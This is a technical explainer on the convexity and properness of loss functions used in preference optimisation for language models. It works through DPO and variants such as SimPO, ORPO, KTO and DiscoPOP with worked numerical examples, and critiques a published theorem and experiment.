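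If a convex function slopes downwards at some point, it is at least as steep everywhere to the left, so it grows without limit in that direction. For outcome 1, the loss at very negative scores approaches the penalty for predicting 0 when the event happens. That penalty is finite if the weight vanishes at 0, so the loss cannot be convex on the whole line. Squared error has a constant weight, but its largest penalty is 1, so it is not convex either, whether the link is the sigmoid or another that covers the whole line.

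We can still use the canonical link and extend the loss in a straight line beyond the link's range, as with the convex form of squared error in the previous section. But if the weight vanishes at 0 and 1, the inverse link becomes infinitely steep near the ends of that range, so a tiny change in the score can cause a large change in the probability.

Reid and Williamson also looked for the convex loss closest to the error count when the model reports a probability directly. They took the lowest weight in the band for g(p) = p. This weight falls from 1 at p = 1/2 to 1/2 at p = 0 and p = 1, and it makes each partial loss a straight line over half of its range. They did not call the resulting loss the best convex substitute. In an appendix, they constructed two proper losses and two data distributions such that the first loss leads to fewer errors on one distribution and the second loss leads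 to fewer on the other. They conjectured that no convex proper loss is best in general.

An unlimited penalty is necessary but not sufficient for convexity on the whole line. Log loss has an unlimited penalty, but it can become non-convex if another inverse link replaces the sigmoid. One such link is q(v) = 1/2 + arctan(v)/π, which approaches 0 and 1 much more slowly than the sigmoid. The loss −log q(v) is 3.45 at a score of −10 and 5.75 at −100. Halfway between them, at −55, a convex loss would be at most 4.60, but this one is 5.15. *Selective Matching Losses* (2025) gives further examples, in which transforming the score before applying the sigmoid makes the loss non-convex. The usual way to avoid the problem is to use the canonical link. *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks* (2026), which designs proper losses for causal inference, recommends it for this reason.

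### One input has no false minimum

Even when a strictly proper loss is not convex, its expected value at a single input falls until q(v) = η and rises after that, as the formula for the slope showed.

Such a function is quasi-convex, meaning that for every level α the set of scores where the function is at most α is an interval. Reid and Williamson prove this for every proper loss with a smooth, invertible link. Their printed definition reverses the inequality, with "at least α" instead of "at most α", but they prove the correct property.

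For squared error with a sigmoid and a true probability of 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 + (σ(v) − 0.7)², where v is the score. As v increases, the loss falls from near 0.7 to 0.21 at v = 0.847, then rises towards 0.3. The curve is almost flat at both ends, so it is not convex, but it has only one minimum. Gradient descent on this one score therefore always moves towards the right answer.

The score may move slowly, however. Suppose the outcome is always 1 and the score moves at a speed equal to the size of the slope. Under the logistic loss, the score takes 7 units of time to go from −6 to 0. Under squared error with a sigmoid, it takes 212, and starting at −7 instead of −6 multiplies that time by nearly e.

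Quasi-convexity also explains why Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos's boosting algorithm, which uses the Savage loss, can work. The algorithm adds one simple classifier at a time, and they derive each addition by minimising the expected loss separately at every input. In their experiments, it converged in fewer iterations than boosting methods with convex losses. But models generally use the same parameters for many inputs, and a sum of quasi-convex losses need not be quasi-convex.

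### The link implied by a margin loss

So far we have started with a loss and a link and derived the function of the score from them. In preference learning, developers often start with a margin loss φ instead. To tell whether φ is proper, we have to find which probability, if any, a given margin represents.

At the minimum of the expected loss, ηφ(v) + (1 − η)φ(−v), the slope is zero, so

ηφ'(v) = (1 − η)φ'(−v).

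Solving for η gives the implied link,

q(v) = φ'(−v) / (φ'(−v) + φ'(v)).

Reid and Williamson show that no other inverse link can make the margin loss proper. Whether this one does depends on its shape. The slope of the expected loss can be written as

−(φ'(v) + φ'(−v)) · (q(v) − η).

The first factor is positive if φ is strictly decreasing. If q is also strictly increasing, the slope changes sign exactly once, from negative to positive, at the score where q(v) = η, so the loss is strictly proper over the range of q. This argument does not require φ to be convex.

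A margin loss passes the test if φ is decreasing and strictly convex. As v grows, φ becomes less steep at v and steeper at −v, so q increases. Other margin losses need checking one by one.

| Margin loss φ(v) | Implied link q(v) | Convex? | Strictly proper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, log(1 + e^(−v)) | σ(v) | Yes | Yes |
| Boosting, e^(−v) | σ(2v) | Yes | Yes |
| Savage, (1 − σ(2v))² | σ(2v) | No | Yes |
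| Squared error with a sigmoid, (1 − σ(v))² | σ(v) | No | Yes |
| Absolute error with a sigmoid, 1 − σ(v) | 1/2 at every score | No | No |
| Hinge, max(1 − v, 0) | 1/2 for v between −1 and 1, then 0 or 1 outside | Yes | No |

The last two rows show that both convex and non-convex margin losses can fail to be strictly proper. Absolute error with a sigmoid has the same slope at v and −v, so its implied link is always 1/2. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is convex but not strictly convex. It can identify the more likely outcome, but its implied link takes only three values, so you cannot recover the probability from the score.

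Using the wrong link gives wrong probabilities even if the loss is strictly proper. With boosting's loss, the best score v is 0.424 when the true probability is 0.7. The implied link σ(2v) converts this score back to 0.7, but the ordinary sigmoid converts it to 0.604.

The Bradley–Terry model settles the link in advance. If the margin m is to equal the difference in rewards, the implied link of the margin loss has to be the sigmoid. This requires φ'(−m) = e^m φ'(m), and the decreasing losses that satisfy it are those with

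φ'(m) = −(1 − σ(m)) · s(m),

where s is any positive function with s(−m) = s(m). Setting s(m) = 1 gives the logistic loss that DPO uses. Setting s(m) = 2σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) gives squared error with a sigmoid, which is not convex. Its expected value for a 70–30 split among annotators is lowest at a margin of 0.847, just as DPO's is.

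## Must the loss used in preference optimisation be convex?

A preference loss can recover the true preference probabilities without being convex in the margin, as squared error with a sigmoid does. Zhou and colleagues make a much broader claim in *DPO Unchained*, whose subtitle calls the convexity of DPO's loss "dispensable". A strictly proper loss has two parts, one for each outcome, and they prove that every strictly decreasing margin loss is one part of some strictly proper loss, under almost any model of how people choose. But preference training applies that one part to both outcomes, so the theorem does not guarantee that minimising the training objective recovers the preference probabilities. Minimising it fails to recover them for some of the losses the theorem covers, including the one in the paper's experiment.

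### Penalty, choice function and choice loss

The paper appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. An earlier version by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, *Principled Foundations for Preference Optimization*, came out in July 2025. Both treat DPO as a combination of a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a model of how people choose between two answers, and a loss on the predicted choices. A developer can change any one of these and keep the others.

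In DPO the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Zhou and colleagues derive a more general form by considering repeated training. Suppose a developer trains a model and then uses it as the reference model for a second round. Whatever the new rewards are, the penalty should be lowest when the policy still equals that model. They express this as a properness condition, and it makes the penalty the regret of a proper loss over all possible answers. If L_y(π) is the loss that policy π incurs when the outcome is answer y, the best policy satisfies

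r(x, y) = L_y(π_ref) − L_y(π) + λ(x),

provided that it gives every answer a positive probability. The term λ(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another, just as β log Z(x) did in DPO. With log loss, L_y(π) is −log π(y|x), and the formula gives DPO's log-ratio with β = 1.

The choice function F turns a difference in rewards into a probability. People choose y₁ with probability F(v) and y₂ with probability F(−v), where v is the reward of y₁ minus the reward of y₂. F has to be strictly increasing, and F(v) + F(−v) can be at most 1. In the Bradley–Terry model, F is the sigmoid and the sum is always 1. If the sum is less than 1, the remainder is the probability that a person abstains. For example, F(v) = 0.6 and F(−v) = 0.2 mean that 60 per cent choose y₁, 20 per cent choose y₂ and 20 per cent abstain.

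Zhou and colleagues derive F from axioms about choice, which they adapt from mathematical psychology. The central axiom is monotonicity. Suppose people prefer A to B at least as strongly as A′ to B′, and B to C at least as strongly as B′ to C′. Then they must prefer A to C at least as strongly as A′ to C′. This must hold if the strength of a preference depends on a difference between two numbers, because the difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences. Further axioms restrict when people may abstain. For instance, they must be able to compare an answer with itself.

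The older theory also needed an axiom called solvability. Roughly, if answer A beats C 40 per cent of the time and B beats C 80 per cent, then for every rate in between there must be an answer that beats C at that rate. This is hard to justify for texts. Zhou and colleagues replace this axiom with lotteries, which show one answer with probability α and another with probability 1 − α. In the example, a lottery that shows B with probability 0.75 and A otherwise beats C 70 per cent of the time.

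The last component is a second proper loss, the choice loss, which measures how well F(v) predicts people's choices. DPO uses log loss for both the choice loss and the penalty, but the two can differ. Zhou and colleagues point out that ORPO, a variant of DPO, keeps log loss for the choices and changes the penalty, while RRHF, another preference method, keeps DPO's penalty and changes the choice loss.

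If F is the inverse of the choice loss's canonical link, the loss is convex in the score. DPO meets this condition, as do most of the variants that Zhou and colleagues classify. Zhou and colleagues drop the condition to allow non-convex losses.

### The theorem and its construction

Their Theorem 4.3 starts from a margin loss and a choice function instead of a proper loss. Let φ be any strictly decreasing function of the margin, and F any strictly increasing function from the real numbers to the interval [0, 1]. Then there is a strictly proper loss (ℓ₀, ℓ₁) such that, for every v,

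ℓ₀(F(v)) = φ(−v).

Outcome 0 means that the person chose y₂. The margin is then −v, so φ(−v) is the training loss for that outcome. (Zhou and colleagues state the theorem for an increasing function, which here is φ(−v).)

The proof constructs the missing partial loss ℓ₁ from ℓ₀. For each probability p, it sets ℓ₀(p) = φ(−v), where v is the score at which F(v) = p. Both F(v) and φ(−v) increase with v, so ℓ₀ increases with p.

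The next step is to find the Bayes risk H. Savage's representation requires ℓ₀(p) = H(p) − pH'(p). Dividing both sides by p² turns the right-hand side into minus the derivative of H(p)/p. Integrating gives

H(p) = p · (K − I(p)), where I(p) is the integral of ℓ₀(t)/t² from t = a to t = p.

K can be any constant, and a any starting point between 0 and 1. The other half of Savage's representation, ℓ₁(p) = H(p) + (1 − p)H'(p), then supplies the missing partial loss:

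ℓ₁(p) = K − I(p) − ((1 − p)/p) · ℓ₀(p).

If ℓ₀ is differentiable with a positive slope, the weight function is w(p) = −H''(p) = ℓ₀'(p)/p. This is positive, so H is strictly concave and the loss is strictly proper. The proof relies on φ always sloping downwards, but not on φ being convex.

The exponential loss, φ(m) = e^(−m), gives a simple example. If F is the sigmoid, then φ(−v) = e^v, which is p/(1 − p) in terms of the probability. The weight is 1/(p(1 − p)²). With a = 1/2 and K = 1, the missing partial loss is

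ℓ₁(p) = −log(p/(1 − p)),

or simply −v. The strictly proper loss is thus e^v when the person chooses y₂ and −v when the person chooses y₁. If 90 per cent of people choose y₁, its expected value is 0.1e^v − 0.9v, which is lowest when e^v = 9. That gives v = 2.20, and the sigmoid converts 2.20 back to 0.9.

φ must be decreasing. If it rose anywhere, ℓ₀ would fall over the corresponding probabilities and the weight there would be negative, so ℓ₀ could not belong to a proper loss. This excludes the squared loss of identity preference optimisation (IPO), which rises once the margin passes a target.

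Much of the theorem was already known. Reid and Williamson observed in 2010 that once the link and one partial loss are chosen, properness determines the other partial loss. Their version assumes that the partial losses are differentiable. Zhou and colleagues' construction also covers losses with corners, and they connect it to models of choice that allow abstention.

Some pairs of margin loss and choice loss have no valid choice function connecting them, so a developer cannot always choose both freely. Zhou and colleagues give the example of the exponential loss with log loss. For e^v to equal −log(1 − F(v)), the choice function F(v) would have to be 1 − exp(−e^v), which is 0.632 at v = 0. Two equally good answers would then each be chosen 63.2 per cent of the time, and the probabilities would add up to more than 1.

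### Training uses one partial loss twice

Theorem 4.3 concerns a pair of partial losses, but preference training uses only one function, φ. The derivation below combines the theorem with Reid and Williamson's implied link to examine this difference. It is not a published result.

Suppose that nobody abstains and a share η of people prefer y₁ to y₂. The expected value of the strictly proper loss in the theorem is

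η ℓ₁(F(v)) + (1 − η) ℓ₀(F(v)).

Preference training minimises

η φ(v) + (1 − η) φ(−v).

The terms for people who prefer y₂ are the same, because φ(−v) = ℓ₀(F(v)). But the terms for people who prefer y₁ can differ, because φ(v) is ℓ₀(F(−v)) and not ℓ₁(F(v)). Without abstention F(−v) = 1 − F(v), so the two agree only if, up to a constant,

ℓ₁(p) = ℓ₀(1 − p).

A loss with this property is called symmetric. The ℓ₁ that the theorem constructs need not be symmetric. Zhou and colleagues remark that in the canonical case, if people can't abstain, DPO's simplification to a single convex function works only when the choice loss is symmetric. But Theorem 4.3 does not require a symmetric loss.

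Absolute error with a sigmoid shows how much this matters. Its margin loss, φ(m) = 1 − σ(m), is strictly decreasing, so the theorem applies. If F is the sigmoid, ℓ₀(p) = p, and the construction gives ℓ₁(p) = p − log p, up to a constant. This pair is strictly proper because the expected loss, p − η log p, is lowest at p = η. However, preference training would use 1 − σ(m) for both outcomes, so even a 51 per cent majority would push the margin towards infinity.

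The exponential loss causes a milder problem. Its implied link is σ(2v), so its best margin is always half the true log-odds. For a 90–10 split, that margin is 1.10, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.75. In DPO, this has the same effect as doubling β, so halving β could correct it. For other losses, the error varies with η, so no single rescaling corrects it.

Allowing people to abstain still doesn't let the developer pair an arbitrary φ with an arbitrary F, because a standard preference dataset contains only pairs for which someone chose an answer. If 60 per cent choose y₁, 20 per cent choose y₂ and the rest abstain, y₁ wins 75 per cent of the recorded choices, and the best margin is the one at which the implied link of φ equals 0.75. For this margin to be the true difference in rewards, the implied link has to be F(v)/(F(v) + F(−v)).

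If nobody abstains, a developer can still use both partial losses, by averaging over the two orders in which a pair could be listed. Under one order the chosen answer is y₁ and the loss is ℓ₁(F(m)). Under the other it is y₂, and the loss is ℓ₀(F(−m)). The average,

½ [ℓ₁(F(m)) + ℓ₀(F(−m))],

is a margin loss whose implied link is F. Zhou and colleagues use a similar symmetrising step to build the penalty in one of their recipes.

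For the exponential loss, this average is (e^(−m) − m)/2, and its best margin for a 90–10 split is 2.20, which is the correct value. For absolute error with a sigmoid, the average is ½(1 − log σ(m)). This is DPO's logistic loss apart from a constant and a factor of ½, so the correction turns this non-convex loss into a convex one.

### How much freedom remains

Because of symmetry, a developer can freely choose only half of the margin loss. Reid and Williamson prove that half of one partial loss determines the whole of a symmetric proper loss. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the implied link must be the sigmoid, which requires φ'(−m) = e^m φ'(m). The slope at each positive margin m therefore determines the slope at −m.

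Suppose a developer wants the exponential loss e^(−m) for correctly ranked pairs, where m is positive. Its slope at m is −e^(−m), so the slope at −m has to be −1. The loss for wrongly ranked pairs, where m is negative, is therefore the straight line 1 − m. Reid and Williamson give this loss, apart from a constant, as a worked example written in terms of probabilities. The full loss is convex and recovers the right probabilities under the ordinary sigmoid.

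A loss that flattens faster at positive margins can be non-convex. Take φ(m) = ½e^(−2m) for m ≥ 0, which has slope −e^(−2m). The slope at −m must then be −e^(−m), so for negative margins the loss is 3/2 − e^m, which is concave and approaches 3/2 as the margin goes to −∞. The two halves have the same value and slope at zero, and the loss is strictly proper under the Bradley–Terry model.

The loss is convex on wrongly ranked pairs only if its slope on correctly ranked pairs shrinks no faster than e^(−m) as the margin m grows. The logistic loss meets this condition, but squared error with a sigmoid does not, because its slope shrinks roughly like e^(−2m).

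The table compares these losses when 90 per cent of people prefer one answer. A loss that fits the Bradley–Terry model should give 0.90 in the last column.

| Margin loss | Convex? | Best margin | Sigmoid of best margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, log(1 + e^(−m)) | Yes | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| Exponential, e^(−m) | Yes | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| e^(−m) for m ≥ 0, 1 − m for m < 0 | Yes | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| ½e^(−2m) for m ≥ 0, 3/2 − e^m for m < 0 | No | 2.20 | 0.90 |
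| Absolute error with a sigmoid, 1 − σ(m) | No | No finite value | Approaches 1 |

Some convex and some non-convex losses recover the correct probability. These losses all have the same ratio between their slopes at m and −m.

### The loss in Zhou and colleagues' experiment

Zhou and colleagues test a non-convex loss that is meant to combine two advantages. The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in size, which helps with statistical guarantees about new data. The exponential loss is more strongly curved, which can make training converge faster, but its slope grows without limit as the margin becomes more negative. Their loss follows the exponential until the margin falls below a threshold, and then bends over:

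- φ_a(m) = e^(−m) when m is at least log(2/a),
- φ_a(m) = a − (a²/4)e^m when m is below log(2/a).

The parameter a is at least 2. At the threshold, both formulas give a loss of a/2 and a slope of −a/2, so the pieces join smoothly. Below the threshold the loss is concave and levels off at a. With a = 3, for example, the threshold is −0.41, the slope is never steeper than 1.5, and the loss never exceeds 3.

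The loss is strictly decreasing, so Theorem 4.3 applies to it. But its implied link shows that it cannot represent strong agreement between people. At margins v between 0 and log(a/2), both v and −v lie on the exponential part, and the implied link is σ(2v). Beyond log(a/2), −v lies on the bent part. The slopes are then

φ_a'(v) = −e^(−v) and φ_a'(−v) = −(a²/4)e^(−v).

Their ratio no longer depends on v, so the implied link stays constant at

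q(v) = a²/(a² + 4).

For a = 3 this is 9/13, or about 0.69. A strictly proper loss needs an implied link that keeps increasing, so φ_a is not strictly proper when training uses it for both outcomes.

The expected loss shows what happens to a pair on which people agree more strongly. Beyond v = log(a/2), it is

(1 − η)a + (η − (1 − η)a²/4) · e^(−v).

If η is above a²/(a² + 4), the factor in front of e^(−v) is positive, so the expected loss keeps falling as v increases. With a = 3, even a 70–30 split has no finite best margin, whereas the logistic loss has its minimum at 0.847 for the same split. In DPO, an infinite margin means that the policy gives the rejected answer zero probability relative to the chosen one, although 30 per cent of people prefer it.

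Two things limit the practical effect. First, the slope that pushes the margin up shrinks like e^(−v), and for a 70–30 split it is small to begin with. The expected loss falls only from 0.917 at v = 0.41 to 0.9 at infinity, so a short training run would not move the margin far. Second, if a dataset contains a pair only once, the logistic loss for that single label also keeps falling as the margin grows. The difference matters when the model has to fit many similar pairs on which people disagree. The logistic loss then balances the conflicting labels at a finite margin, while φ_a does so only if the majority is small enough.

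Averaging over the two orders, with the sigmoid as F, would correct the implied link. The resulting loss is still non-convex, but its slope approaches −½ at very negative margins, so it no longer levels off as the ranking gets worse.

### What the experiment found

Zhou and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on 1,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, in 200 steps of eight pairs each. They compared models trained with φ_a to one trained with the exponential loss, using the prompts of AlpacaEval 2, a standard test of how well models follow instructions. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, judged which answers were better. The results come from two runs.

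| a | Margin below which φ_a differs from the exponential loss | Steepest slope | Highest probability the implied link can give | Win rate against the exponential loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.41 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 53.0% |
| 6 | −1.10 | 3 | 0.90 | 54.5% |
| 10 | −1.61 | 5 | 0.96 | 44.6% |

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts. If the two models were equally good and each prompt were an independent trial, the win rate would have a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The win rate is then 2.6 standard errors above 50 per cent for a = 6, 1.7 above for a = 3, and 3.1 below for a = 10. If each figure averages two independent runs of all the prompts, the standard error is about 1.2 points, and all three results are more standard errors away from 50 per cent. Either way, the difference between a = 3 and a = 6 is too small to show which is better.

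These estimates include only the variation between prompts. Training the same model again with a different order of examples can also change the win rate, and two runs are too few to measure by how much. The result for a = 10 suggests that this variation may be large. As a increases, φ_a approaches the exponential loss, and with a = 10 the two differ only for pairs with a margin below −1.61. We would therefore expect the win rate for a = 10 to be the closest to 50 per cent, but it is the furthest away. The effect of a on quality may be irregular, but chance differences between training runs are a simpler explanation.

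The set-up may also have reduced the advantage φ_a was designed to have. Zhou and colleagues clipped the gradient, scaling it down whenever its overall length exceeded 1. Clipping prevents a few badly ranked pairs from causing a huge step, even with the exponential loss. Those pairs can still dominate the step's direction, and φ_a could help with that.

Zhou and colleagues call this a toy experiment and say it does not support firm conclusions. It shows that a small language model can train on a non-convex preference loss for 200 steps without an obvious collapse in quality. But the experiment compares φ_a with the exponential loss, so the win rates do not show whether φ_a is better or worse than the logistic loss that DPO uses.

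## Which preference objectives are non-convex, and where does the non-convexity come from?

A preference objective can be non-convex in the model's parameters for two reasons. The margin loss φ may itself be non-convex, or the margin m may depend on the parameters in a curved way. The chain rule separates the two. For a single parameter θ,

d²φ(m(θ))/dθ² = φ''(m) · m'(θ)² + φ'(m) · m''(θ).

The first term is negative only where φ is concave. The second is zero if the margin is linear in θ. For a decreasing loss, φ' is negative, so the second term is negative wherever the margin curves upwards. With many parameters, the same formula holds along every straight line through the parameter space. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) splits the curvature of DPO's loss in this way.

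DPO's loss is convex in the margin, so DPO can be non-convex in the model's parameters only if the margin is a nonlinear function of them. Whether DPO is non-convex therefore depends on how the model assigns probabilities to answers.

### One score for each whole answer

Suppose a prompt has a fixed list of possible answers and the model gives each answer y one adjustable score s_y, usually called a logit. With a softmax, the log-probability of an answer is

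log π(y|x) = s_y − log Z, where Z is the sum of exp(s) over all the answers.

Both answers in a pair have the same log Z, so it disappears when we subtract one log-probability from the other. DPO's margin becomes

m = β(s_w − s_l) − a constant from the reference model.

The margin is linear in the scores, so the DPO loss is convex in them. If each score is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, the margin is also linear in the weights. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) uses this fact to reduce DPO with a log-linear policy to logistic regression.

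Several recent papers rely on the same cancellation. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO is convex in the log-ratios β log(π/π_ref) and concludes that a policy whose log-ratios match the true rewards is a global minimum. The log-ratios are constrained because probabilities must sum to one, but adding the same constant to all of them restores the sum without changing any margin. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that IPO is convex when each answer has its own logit, then makes the parallel argument for DPO.

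The same cancellation occurs when answers are numbers instead of texts. Kim and colleagues study a policy that draws its answer from a normal distribution with mean w·x and a fixed spread, where x is a list of inputs and w a list of weights. The log-probability of each answer contains the square of w·x. This term is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the margin, which is then linear in w. The second derivative they calculate is never negative.

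These results are about convexity in the scores, and a loss that is convex in the scores can be non-convex in the policy's probabilities. The DPO loss is an example. When the reference model assigns equal probability to two answers, and the policy assigns p to the chosen one and 1 − p to the other, the DPO loss with β = 0.1 is 0.517 at p = 0.98, 0.490 at p = 0.99 and 0 at p = 1. A convex function of p with the same values at 0.98 and 1 would be at most 0.259 at 0.99.

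Convexity also does not make the best policy unique. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, so Han and colleagues limit the parameters to directions that comparisons can reveal. They show that the DPO loss of a log-linear policy is then strongly convex, meaning that its curvature never falls below some positive number. A bigger problem is that DPO does not determine the probabilities of answers that nobody compares, as Kim and colleagues prove. If people compare only answers A and B, a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.35, 0.15 and 0.5 has the same DPO loss as one that gives them 0.07, 0.03 and 0.9.

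### One token at a time

A language model does not hold a list of whole answers. It writes an answer token by token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and applies the softmax function. The log-probability of the answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out for DPO. Each step therefore has its own normaliser,

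A = log(the sum of exp(z) over the vocabulary),

where z is the logit of a token given everything before it.

While two answers share the same opening, their normalisers are identical and cancel. They also cancel at the first token where the answers differ, because the model chooses both tokens from the same distribution. After that, the model is continuing two different texts, with different logits and different normalisers. The margin is

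m = (a part that is linear in the logits) − β · (sum of the later A's for the chosen answer) + β · (sum of the later A's for the rejected answer).

Each A is a convex function of its logits, so the margin is a linear function plus the difference between two convex functions. In general, it is neither convex nor concave. This is true even when the logits are linear in the parameters, because each A is then convex in the parameters and the margin still contains the difference between them.

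The two sums have opposite effects on convexity. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) proves that the negative log-probability of a token is convex in the logits, so making the chosen answer more likely is a convex problem. The non-convexity comes from the sum for the rejected answer.

Here is a small example. There are two tokens, a and b. The chosen answer is "aa" and the rejected answer is "ba". Let u be the logit of a minus the logit of b when the first token was b, so the model completes the rejected answer with probability σ(u). Every other choice is fifty-fifty, β is 1, and the reference model is uniform. The DPO loss for this pair is then

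log(1 + 2σ(u)).

The DPO loss equals 0.035, 0.693 and 1.087 at u = −4, 0 and 4. The outer two values average 0.561, which is less than the middle value, so the loss is not convex in u. A convex function cannot rise and then level off, but this loss rises towards a ceiling of log 3 as u increases, because the probability of the second token cannot exceed 1.

The slope shows what this does to training. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to each logit. For the logit of a token in the rejected answer, it is

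β σ(−m) · (1 − the probability of that token).

In the example, the slope is 0.25 at u = 0 but 0.012 at u = 4. When the model is almost certain to write the rejected answer's next token, training barely changes that token's logit, even though the pair's loss is still high.

This non-convexity is fairly harmless if every context has its own freely adjustable logits. A full table of token logits can then represent the same policies as a table of whole-answer scores, namely all those without zero probabilities. Once we fix the arbitrary constant in each set of scores, converting one table to the other is a smooth, reversible change of coordinates. Such a change cannot give zero slope to a point that had a nonzero slope, so every point with zero slope is still a global minimum. This argument does not extend to real language models, which use the same parameters in all contexts.

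*Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* gives some evidence that curvature in the logits affects training. It compares supervised training with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use in the older, two-stage method. The supervised loss is convex in the logits at each step, and PPO's loss is not. In the experiments, PPO's largest gradients came from tokens that training was making less likely, especially those with a probability near 0.5. Replacing PPO's loss with one that is convex in the logits made training more stable. But the replacement also changes the target the model learns from, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of convexity.

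### GPO and SLiC keep DPO's margin

The simplest way to change DPO is to keep its margin and replace the logistic loss. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of such losses, called GPO. A GPO loss is the average of f(m) over preference pairs, where f is any convex function that slopes downwards at m = 0. GPO losses are therefore convex in the margin, and with whole-answer scores they are also convex in the scores.

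DPO and IPO both belong to this family. So does SLiC, or sequence likelihood calibration, which Tang and colleagues write as the hinge loss,

max(0, 1 − m).

The loss is zero once the margin reaches 1, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by at least that much stop affecting training. The original SLiC also has a supervised term that rewards the model for reproducing good answers, and this term is convex in whole-answer scores too.

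Tang and colleagues list six classical losses as convex options for f, but one of them, the Savage loss, is not convex. In their scaling it is 1/(1 + e^m)², the squared error of a sigmoid's output. A developer who chose it would have a non-convex preference loss.

Whether a loss is convex may make little difference at the start of training. The policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so every margin starts at zero. For small margins, Tang and colleagues approximate f by a linear term, which favours the chosen answer, and a squared term, which keeps the policy near the reference model. The ratio |f''(0)/f'(0)|, multiplied by β, sets the strength of the squared term relative to the linear one. This ratio is 0 for the hinge loss, 1 for the exponential loss, and 1/2 for both the logistic loss used in DPO and squared error with a sigmoid. It is 1/2 for every smooth margin loss that fits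 the Bradley–Terry model, convex or not, because the symmetric factor s(m) in the slope of such a loss is flat at zero. These losses differ in shape only once some margins have moved well away from zero.

Tang and colleagues found, in a controlled experiment and on a summarisation task, that the GPO variants they tested performed about equally well after tuning β, though the best β differed between variants. Zhou and colleagues point out that almost all variants of DPO still use a convex margin loss. The methods below mostly change the margin rather than the loss.

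### SimPO divides by length

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, removes the reference model and averages the log-probability of each answer over its tokens. Its loss is log(1 + e^(−m)) with

m = (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ,

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer and γ is a margin that the chosen answer has to exceed. Averaging stops long answers from being penalised merely for having more tokens.

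It also stops the normaliser from cancelling. With one score per whole answer, log Z now enters the two halves of the margin with different weights, which leaves

β(1/|y_l| − 1/|y_w|) · log Z.

If the answers are equally long, this coefficient is zero and SimPO is convex in the scores. If the chosen answer is shorter, the coefficient is negative and the margin is concave. The loss is still convex, because it is a decreasing convex function of the margin. SimPO loses its guarantee of convexity only when the chosen answer is longer.

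For example, let the rejected answer have one token and the chosen answer two, with β = 2 and γ = 0. Give both answers a score of 0, and give a third answer a score of c. The margin is log(2 + e^c), so the loss varies only with the score of an answer outside the pair. At c = −4, 0 and 4, the loss is 0.402, 0.288 and 0.018. The average of the losses at −4 and 4 is 0.210, which is less than the loss at 0, so the loss is not convex. Raising c makes both answers in the pair less likely by the same factor, but the average log-probability per token falls twice as fast for the one-token answer. DPO's loss for the pair would not depend on c.

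### ORPO compares odds

ORPO, from Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), also works without a reference model. It adds two losses together. One is the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen answer, and the other is λ times the logistic loss with

m = log(P_w/(1 − P_w)) − log(P_l/(1 − P_l)).

P_w and P_l are the geometric means of the token probabilities in the chosen and rejected answers. The margin compares the log-odds of the two answers, not their log-probabilities.

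For one-token answers, P is just the probability of the answer, and its log-odds are

s_y − log(the sum of exp(s) over all the other answers).

The two halves of the margin each contain a sum that leaves out a different answer, so the sums do not cancel. If there are only two possible answers, the margin is 2(s_w − s_l), which is linear. With three or more, the margin is again a linear function plus a difference between two convex functions.

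The supervised loss is convex in the scores and can offset this, but not for pairs that the model ranks badly. For example, with λ = 0.1 and scores of −5 for the chosen answer and 0 for the rejected one, the total loss is 5.995, 5.945 and 5.847 when a third answer scores −7, −5 and −3. The middle loss is above the average of the other two, 5.921, so the total loss is not convex.

### KTO scores one answer at a time

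KTO, which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, does not need pairs. Annotators mark single answers as desirable or undesirable. The method takes its name from Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. KTO computes

v = β(log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − z),

where the reference point z is an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference model overall. Training treats z as a constant when it computes the gradient. The loss is λ_D(1 − σ(v)) for a desirable answer and λ_U σ(v) for an undesirable one, with weights λ_D and λ_U that the developer sets.

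KTO has both sources of non-convexity. Its loss is 1 − σ(v) for desirable answers, which is concave for negative v, and σ(v) for undesirable answers, which is concave for positive v. The loss is therefore concave wherever v has the wrong sign for the label. The log-probability of a single answer also contains a log Z term, which remains because the loss doesn't subtract the log-probability of a second answer.

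KTO's loss has the same form as absolute error with a sigmoid, so it is not strictly proper either.

### A loss that a language model proposed

In these methods, people chose the loss. Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had a language model do it. They prompted the model to write new preference losses as code, trained another model with each one, and reported the scores back so that it could propose better losses. They named one of the results DiscoPOP. With m for DPO's margin, it is

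φ(m) = (1 − σ(m/τ)) · log(1 + e^(−m)) + σ(m/τ) · e^(−m), with τ = 0.05.

The factor σ(m/τ) acts as a switch. For clearly negative margins the loss is DPO's logistic loss, and for clearly positive ones it is the exponential loss. The exponential loss is higher than the logistic loss at every margin, so the switch creates a hump:

| Margin m | −1 | −0.119 | 0 | 0.072 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
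| DiscoPOP loss | 1.313 | 0.786 | 0.847 | 0.878 | 0.607 |

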